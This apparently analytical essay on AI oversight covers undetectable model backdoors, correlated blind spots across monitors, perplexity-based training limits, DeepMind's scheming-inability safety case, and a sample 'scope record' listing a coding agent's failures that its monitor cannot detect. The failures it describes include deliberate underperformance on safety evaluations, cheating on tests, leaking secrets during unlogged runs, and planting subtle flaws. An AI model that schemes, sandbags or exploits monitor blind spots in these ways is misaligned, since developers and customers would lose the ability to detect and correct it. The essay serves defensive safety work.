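Inspection can't always rule out a planted fault, even in theory. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in a model it trains for a customer. The backdoor is a hidden fault that changes the model's answer when someone makes a small, secret change to the input. If a bank bought such a model to assess loans, anyone who knew the secret could get an application approved.

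Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that if the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one without a backdoor. This also holds for certain simple types of model even if the bank can inspect every parameter. The proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions that particular mathematical problems take too long to solve in practice.

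These results rule out a general guarantee that enough testing will find every backdoor. If a developer obtains a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, a clean test therefore doesn't justify leaving backdoors out of the threat model. The results concern a deliberate attacker, and don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable faults by accident. The result for full inspection also doesn't cover today's large language models.

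In a later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that a user can sometimes remove such a fault without detecting it. The method relies on a known pattern in the correct answers. Suppose the correct price of cloth is proportional to its length, and someone has rigged a pricing model to give the wrong price only for 7 metres. A buyer can get the right price by adding the model's prices for 3 metres and 4 metres, without ever learning whether the model had a fault.

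In the real method, the user chooses the other questions at random, so an attacker can't prepare for them. The paper gives one technique that cleans a whole model and others that take less computation and protect the answers to particular questions. None of them needs access to the model's parameters. The guarantee depends on the pattern in the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control. It also requires the model to be right about most randomly chosen questions.

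Those assumptions don't hold for most of what a coding agent does. Nobody can work out the correct fix for one program by adding together fixes for two random programs. The method also can't help if the model is slightly wrong on almost every input, because the answers it combines would be wrong too. It is best seen as proof that a fault can sometimes be removed without being detected, which refutes the claim that nobody can ever act on an undetectable fault.

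More training might also remove a fault that nobody has found, but developers can't count on it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard alignment training, including training on adversarial examples, failed to remove a planted backdoor.

A cruder method is to throw away anything the fault might have affected. After each task, the company could wipe the machine its coding agent used and rebuild it from trusted copies. If the copies were clean, this would remove any hidden program the agent had left there. It wouldn't recover a leaked secret or remove a subtle flaw from the code the company kept.

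### Combining safeguards that fail for different reasons

If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of failures, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent. If half of each monitor's misses instead have a shared cause, such as reasoning that the model never wrote down, both monitors miss the same 5 per cent of failures. Each monitor independently misses about 5.3 per cent of the remaining 95 per cent, so both miss about another 0.3 per cent of all failures. Together they miss about 5.3 per cent, more than five times the independent figure.

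| Monitors, each missing 10% | All fail if misses are independent | All fail if half of misses share a cause | All fail if every miss shares a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

A third monitor with the same weakness is almost useless. The company would do better to keep one of the original monitors and add a much worse one that fails for unrelated reasons. If the original monitor missed 10 per cent of failures and the new one independently missed 30 per cent, only 3 per cent would get past both.

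A developer can test whether two monitors miss failures for the same reasons by planting failures and comparing which ones each monitor misses. If each misses 100 of 1,000 planted failures and their misses are independent, about 10 should get past both. If 53 get past both, the monitors share a weakness. The test covers only the kinds of failure planted, but it can show that multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate how often both monitors miss a failure.

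Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to alignment techniques, which are meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. They point out that ten techniques, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, would have a one in ten billion chance of all failing if their failures were independent, but a 10 per cent chance if their failures were perfectly correlated.

To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques included training on human ratings, debates between two AI systems in front of a human judge, and changing a model's internal representations directly. The conditions included a sudden or extreme increase in AI capability, and developers being unwilling or unable to spend money or give up performance for safety. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions threatened more than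 one technique, but that the techniques differed enough for some research directions to deserve more support.

The analysis was theoretical, so it doesn't provide a measured correlation. It also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which Dung and Mai think could be valuable in a layered defence because they differ in important ways from the techniques studied. That seems plausible, but monitoring can share some of the same weaknesses. A sudden jump in capability could outpace both the training and the monitor, and a company under commercial pressure might cut back on both.

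In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI underestimated its main model, and that one mistake weakened two safeguards that looked separate. It led OpenAI to trust the sandbox too much and leave the chain-of-thought monitors off.

Different kinds of safety evidence can also share a weakness. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the plan for Apollo Research's four-month assessment of OpenAI. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If that reasoning is not detectable, a clean record in tests and internal use is weaker evidence of safety. Apollo's study of training incentives should be less affected, because it looks for a cause of subversion and doesn't depend on detecting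 an attempt.

### Holding back systems that people can't monitor

A developer can also decide not to build or use a model that it can't oversee well enough. Undetectable failures then stay in the threat model as a reason not to proceed. OpenAI's leaders proposed an industry-wide version of this in November 2026.

On November 22, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, to compare models and set shared safety standards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 as skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is like going from about 2.7 equally likely options to about 2.2.

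In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's essay. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but says that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects the main ways of auditing alignment to get worse. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

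This approach is attractive because nobody has to list every danger in advance. The limit would apply to a model with a dangerous ability that no one had predicted, while a framework based on named capabilities might not.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman expanded on the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Monitorability would be the main test for passing the first limit. According to InfoCom, they argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. This goes further than the usual worry about models that hide their intentions, because people might be unable to recognise a failure that the system did not try to hide.

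Much of the criticism concerns perplexity. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models both give the correct next word a probability of one in nine. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 9. The other splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one in three, so its perplexity is 3. They predict the word equally well, but a limit based on raw perplexity would stop the second model much sooner. OpenAI researchers replied that the essay wasn't a specific proposal and that the scores would be easy to adjust.

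In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that a developer could stay within the limit by deliberately making its model's perplexity worse, with little loss of useful ability. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough, since developers can make a model much more capable in later training. Pachocki's plan to combine perplexity with other measurements could help with both problems.

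Pachocki himself warns that nobody knows the lowest perplexity score a model could achieve. According to Mint's *Explained*, as models approach that score, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals of perplexity could therefore allow increasingly large jumps in capability.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is more positive about perplexity. He agrees that the industry needs better ways to track progress and considers perplexity a good candidate for one. That is probably the right role for it. A perplexity score could prompt a closer look at a model, but it can't show that the model is safe.

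If a monitor does badly on the monitorability test, the developer has a strong reason to stop. A pass is weaker evidence for continuing, because the test covers only failures that the testers knew how to create. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or will soon find a way. If he is right, a strict standard could halt progress for years, and developers would be under great pressure to accept a weaker one.

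Neither proposal is specific enough to enforce. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (IBTimes, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's essay doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the later post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

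These gaps matter because restraint puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argues that shared rules would stop careful developers from falling behind. A single company can still refuse to deploy a model it can't monitor, but it has less reason to do so if it expects a rival to release a similar one.

### Deciding which failures to include

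A wide scope also has drawbacks. People can always imagine another way for a model to deceive its developers, and if no test can rule it out, they can argue about it forever. Rescorla warned about this deadlock. Developers do need a rule for excluding threats, but it should not depend on whether they can detect the failure.

A better rule would include a failure in the threat model if someone can describe a credible route from the system's access and abilities to serious harm, and if considering the failure could change a decision. The route needs some support, such as a similar failure in another model, an experiment that deliberately produced the failure, or a theoretical result like the one on backdoors. Deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations easily qualifies, because OpenAI has produced it on request and because a falsely low score could lead a developer to release a dangerous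 model. A company whose agents edit training code could reasonably include an agent that secretly interferes with its successor's training, but a company whose agent only maintains an online shop could not.

A threat model stays manageable if it includes only failures that could change a decision. Once a company has withheld its database credentials from an agent, it doesn't need to investigate more theories about why the agent might delete the data. But if the company learns that the agent can read the credentials in another file, it has to change its safeguards, and that route belongs in the threat model. A developer can also leave out a failure if it has good evidence that the model lacks the necessary ability.

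Failures that nobody has imagined can't pass this test, so a developer still needs a safety margin for them. For failures that do pass, the evidence a developer needs should depend on how much time or money the response takes. Removing a permission that the agent never uses takes a few minutes, so a fairly speculative threat can justify it. Halting a major training run could cost millions of dollars, so the developer should first require a more credible route to harm, or the prospect of much greater harm.

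## Recording what a threat model leaves out

A developer that has chosen its threat model carefully still has to tell other people what it chose. Suppose the company with the coding agent truthfully reports to its customers that its monitor found no leaked secrets last quarter. The customers can't know whether the monitor checked for leaks and found none, didn't check, or couldn't have detected one.

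To tell these cases apart, a customer needs information that the number of alerts doesn't provide: where the company looked, how often its method catches a real failure, and which failures the method can't catch at all.

### What existing rules require

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, comes close to covering this information. Under its Measure 1.1, organisations start by measuring the most significant risks and document any that "will not – or cannot – be measured". But they needn't state whether an unmeasured risk is one they won't measure, and so haven't looked for, or one they can't measure, and so couldn't have found.

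The playbook that accompanies the framework is more demanding. NIST's *Measure* suggests that organisations justify each decision not to measure a risk and list the metrics they considered but didn't use. The list is valuable because a developer might try three tests for deliberate underperformance and publish only the most reassuring one.

In its 2024 profile for generative AI, NIST suggests explaining why a risk can't be measured, for example because the technology doesn't exist or the organisation lacks the resources. It adds, "Include unmeasured risks in marginal risks." Marginal risk usually means the risk a system adds to what existed without it, so an unmeasured risk should still count towards the total. NIST doesn't explain how to count a risk that has no number, though a wide range or a worst-case assumption would do. The action is worded to cover every generative AI risk, but NIST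 lists it only under information integrity, so a team that looked up only the cybersecurity actions would miss it.

Measure 2.6 of the framework makes it harder to document a risk and then forget it. NIST expects the organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe and that its residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance. An organisation can hardly demonstrate either if it leaves unmeasured risks out of the residual risk.

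NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on the framework. Measure 1.1 mentions none of these, so it may well remain, but NIST could still change it for other reasons. NIST will update the playbook once the framework is finished.

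Financial auditors work under a stricter rule, because missing evidence can change their conclusion. Suppose an auditor can't count the stock in a company's overseas warehouse. If the stock figure could be wrong by enough to matter, but the problem is confined to stock, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, meaning the accounts are fair except for the possible effects on that figure. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor declines to give an opinion. In either case, international auditing standards don't let the auditor approve the accounts without reservation and just mention the warehouse in an appendix.

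An AI assessor could follow the same rule. If the assessor couldn't examine the coding agent's unlogged runs, they would have to exclude those runs in the same sentence in which they called the agent safe. If they couldn't observe half of the serious failures, they would give no overall conclusion. The comparison is imperfect because auditors have long experience of judging how large an error must be to matter, while AI assessors have no agreed way to judge how much unobserved risk is too much.

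The model reports required by the EU's Code of Practice fall somewhere between NIST's documentation and an audit. A developer that signs the Code sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model the Code covers. The developer has to justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Measure 1.1 doesn't tie documentation to a decision or include such conditions. But the developer writes the EU report itself, so a risk it overlooked while identifying risks can also be missing from the report.

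### DeepMind's case that Gemini couldn't scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. It claimed that a misaligned model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. DeepMind argued that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, because it had done badly on tests meant to stand in for real scheming. If a model needs both abilities, showing that it lacks either one is enough. The design is sensible because DeepMind didn't have to prove that the model's goals were good.

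The external review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, followed in April 2026. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, about four person-months in total. They first read the case separately so that they wouldn't all settle on the same doubts, then checked its logic, worked out their own routes to severe harm and wrote counter-arguments. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, a reasonable way to offset the bias of a developer reviewing its own model.

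The reviewers struggled to establish what DeepMind was claiming. The headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but DeepMind didn't define severe harm. In a separate paper, the company had left the threshold open as a matter for society. So the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

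DeepMind limited the case to "internal deployment" without explaining who would use the model, for which tasks or with what tools. The phrase could mean use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search, Android and Google Cloud. DeepMind also left unclear whether its claim was about the model alone or the model with its memory, software tools and human supervisors. A model that can't do much harm in a research team's test environment might do a lot if an engineer connects it to the system that updates Android phones.

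The safety case also left unclear whether it covered some risks. DeepMind's safety framework covers misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. In other work the company recognises harm from mistakes and from several AI systems interacting, but the framework covers neither. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case was meant to cover mistakes, or a person misusing a model that was also scheming. For example, it is unclear whether the case covers an agent that deletes a live database by mistake. Taken literally, the headline claim would cover the deletion if it did enough damage, but the paper's argument is about scheming.

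The reviewers then looked for exceptions to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be very good at hiding to cause it. In two earlier software failures, however, a single bad change got through the normal checks without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

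CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers counted as severe. Both incidents were accidents, but if a harmful change can get past ordinary checks by accident, a model could submit a similar one on purpose and would only need to look careless. DeepMind could also answer that accidents don't show what a scheming model could do, but that answer is fairly weak for this reason.

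DeepMind's tests were less varied than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were versions of one problem, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven. They thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Someone who hears that a model did badly on eleven tests will probably assume that the tests covered eleven different problems.

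The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model doesn't reliably show the behaviours DeepMind tested, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use. DeepMind acknowledged that the model might be sandbagging but offered no evidence to rule this out.

Some of these criticisms may be too harsh. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as exploratory research. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but that doesn't settle the question. If the case was exploratory research, it didn't need to name the teams that would use the model. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing its argument so clearly, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

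DeepMind's side of the exchange is mostly missing. One of its researchers explained the intended headline claim before the review began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers don't report any comments.

The vague scope also slowed the review. The reviewers noticed many of the problems on first reading, then spent weeks reconstructing information that DeepMind may already have had. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. A three-month review that started on publication day would have left only one month to use the result.

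### A scope record for the coding agent

DeepMind could probably have answered the reviewers' questions about scope in a few pages with a scope record, a table that lists every serious failure in the risk assessment, including those that a particular oversight method can't detect. Each entry gives the available signal, the detection coverage and the evidence for it, and any reason for excluding the failure from the claim made for the method. It also gives the other safeguards, the residual risk, the person responsible, and the event that would reopen the question.

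The tables below are an example of such a record for the coding agent, with invented test results. The exclusions apply only to the company's claim about its monitor, and all six failures stay in the company's risk assessment.

| Failure | Available signal | Detection coverage and evidence | Reason for exclusion from the monitor's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting production data | The delete command, in logged runs | Flagged all 50 planted deletions | Not excluded for logged runs |
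| Cheating on tests | The code and often the written reasoning, in logged runs | Flagged 90 of 100 planted cases | Not excluded for logged runs |
| Leaking a secret during an unlogged run | Nothing reaches the monitor | Zero; bills from the model's supplier show that a fifth of runs are unlogged | No monitor is running |
| Adding a subtle flaw that reviewers accept | The flawed code | Flagged 4 of 40 planted flaws that reviewers had accepted | The monitor rarely recognises it |
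| Underperforming on a safety evaluation | None known | Flagged none of 50 attempts when testers told the agent to underperform | The reasoning looks like an honest attempt |
| Many small shortfalls on work that is hard to check | None in any single task | Unknown, because the company has no reliable standard to test against | No single piece is bad enough to flag |

| Failure | Other safeguards | Residual risk | Person responsible | What reopens the question |
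|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting production data | Hourly backups that the agent can't reach | Up to an hour of lost data, plus the time to restore the rest | Database manager | A new permission for the agent, or a failed test of the backups |
| Cheating on tests | Extra tests that the agent can't see | Faulty code that passes both sets of tests | Head of testing | Retraining of the model, or a sudden fall in alerts |
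| Leaking a secret during an unlogged run | Passwords that expire after a day | Up to a day of access for whoever has the secret | Head of security | A rise in unlogged runs, or any secret found outside the company |
| Adding a subtle flaw that reviewers accept | Release to 1 per cent of customers first | A flaw that does nothing at first and then affects everyone | Head of code review | A serious flaw found in released code |
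| Underperforming on a safety evaluation | Permissions set as if the agent had the dangerous abilities | No estimate; the company assumes the worst case | Head of AI safety | A new model, a new permission or a new detection method |
| Many small shortfalls on work that is hard to check | Specialists redo 20 randomly chosen tasks a month | No estimate until the company has enough samples | Head of engineering | Specialists' work beating the agent's by an agreed margin, or the agent taking on more critical work |

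The monitor flagged all 50 planted deletions, but the first entry doesn't give its coverage as 100 per cent. A monitor that misses 6 per cent of deletions still has about a one in twenty chance of flagging 50 in a row, so the test only supports a coverage of roughly 94 per cent or more, and only for deletions like the planted ones.

Writing the record also exposes a problem with the original list of six failures, which includes deletion as a detectable failure even though the agent could also delete data during an unlogged run. If deletions are spread evenly across runs, the monitor can flag at most 80 per cent of them. The company therefore has to limit its claim to logged runs, and its customers need to know how many runs that leaves out.

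The record lets customers interpret a quarter without alerts. Such a quarter is good evidence that the agent didn't delete data in logged runs, but it provides little evidence about subtle flaws and none about underperformance. An assessor who followed the auditors' rule could approve the company's claim about its monitor but would decline to call the whole agent safe, because nobody has put a limit on the harm from subtle flaws or underperformance.

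Some entries should prompt the company to fix a gap instead of documenting it. If logging the remaining runs takes an engineer a few days, the company should log them.

When a company records an unobservable failure, it has to pick an event that it can observe, such as the arrival of a new model, as the trigger for reopening the entry. A company that promised to look at underperformance again once its monitor caught the agent doing it could wait forever.

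*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies also define near-misses, which presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. For failures that someone might notice, a company could reopen the relevant entries after either a control incident or a near-miss. But the agencies treat actions caused by a malicious prompt as instructed, so an agent that leaked a secret because of instructions hidden in a web page would not count. The company would need a separate rule for such cases.

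The agencies also recommend a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment. That would be a natural time to reread the record, since the participants can still change the plan.

Each person named in the record needs enough authority to change the safeguard or stop the agent. The leaders who handled OpenAI's incident on July 5 didn't know about the message board that other staff had seen in May, and a record kept within one team could also fail to reach the leaders who need it. Many companies already keep risk registers, which list their risks for managers. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft published by NIST, recommends using the registers of individual parts of an organisation to inform the risk profile for the whole enterprise. Adding scope records to this process could show senior managers which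 risks they are accepting.

### Disclosing blind spots without helping attackers

A list of failures that a monitor can't detect would be useful to an attacker. A dishonest employee who learned that runs on developers' own machines produce no logs would know where to steal a secret without being logged. The agent could also misuse the list if it came across it while reading the company's files. If the list were published, it could end up in the text used to train later models.

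The danger of publishing an entry varies a lot. The unlogged runs are easy to exploit and probably easy to fix, so the company should keep the details private until it has fixed them. Publishing that monitors struggle with deliberate underperformance gives away very little, since OpenAI has already published test results showing it. The company should keep the full record where the agent can't read it, whatever it publishes.

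DeepMind's reviewers accept that a developer may need to withhold its infrastructure layout, the workings of sensitive monitors and the security settings of a particular deployment, but they object to omitting this material without explanation. In their view, the developer should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted outsiders examine it under controlled conditions. They would still like developers to publish the argument's structure, assumptions and limitations.

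For the leaked secret, the public version could state that the monitor doesn't cover every run, that the company limits how long a stolen password works, and that a named outside reviewer has seen the figures. Customers would then know that a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing leaked, and an attacker would not learn which machines to use. GAO's auditors did something similar when they described the NRC's unexplained removal of two weapons without saying which two.

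Customers can't tell a clean restricted review from a suppressed one if the developer chooses the reviewer, pays for the work and can veto publication. The developer should therefore agree in advance that the reviewer may publish its conclusion, or say that it declined to reach one, and may disclose which material the developer withheld. Without that agreement, customers have to rely on the developer's own judgement about its blind spots.

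### Keeping the record from becoming a formality

A company can also complete the record without changing anything it does. Employees can copy old entries into each new version until a manager is signing a long document that nobody has read. Common Criteria certificates came with stated assumptions, and many buyers ignored them. The reviewers of DeepMind's case warn that a safety case helps only in a culture that uses it to understand risks and doesn't treat it as a "compliance deliverable". Their review shows that missing information made one safety case hard to assess, but it doesn't establish whether better records prevent accidents.

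A company can shorten the record by grouping failures that have the same cause and the same remedy. For example, 30 things that could go wrong in an unlogged run need only one entry, which lists the most serious consequences. The company can also leave out any failure that lacks a credible route to serious harm or couldn't affect a decision.

The most important exclusions belong next to the claim they limit. "Our monitor flagged 90 of 100 planted cases of cheating, but a fifth of our runs are unlogged" is harder to misread than a figure of 90 per cent on page 1 and a note about logging on page 60. Auditors likewise put a qualification in the opinion itself.

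To check whether anyone uses the record, an outsider can pick a few entries and ask the people responsible to explain them. The head of security, for example, should know roughly how many runs are unlogged and why. The outsider can also check whether any entry has led to a new test, a narrower permission or a delayed release. If none has, and the company has replaced its model twice in a year, the record is probably a formality.
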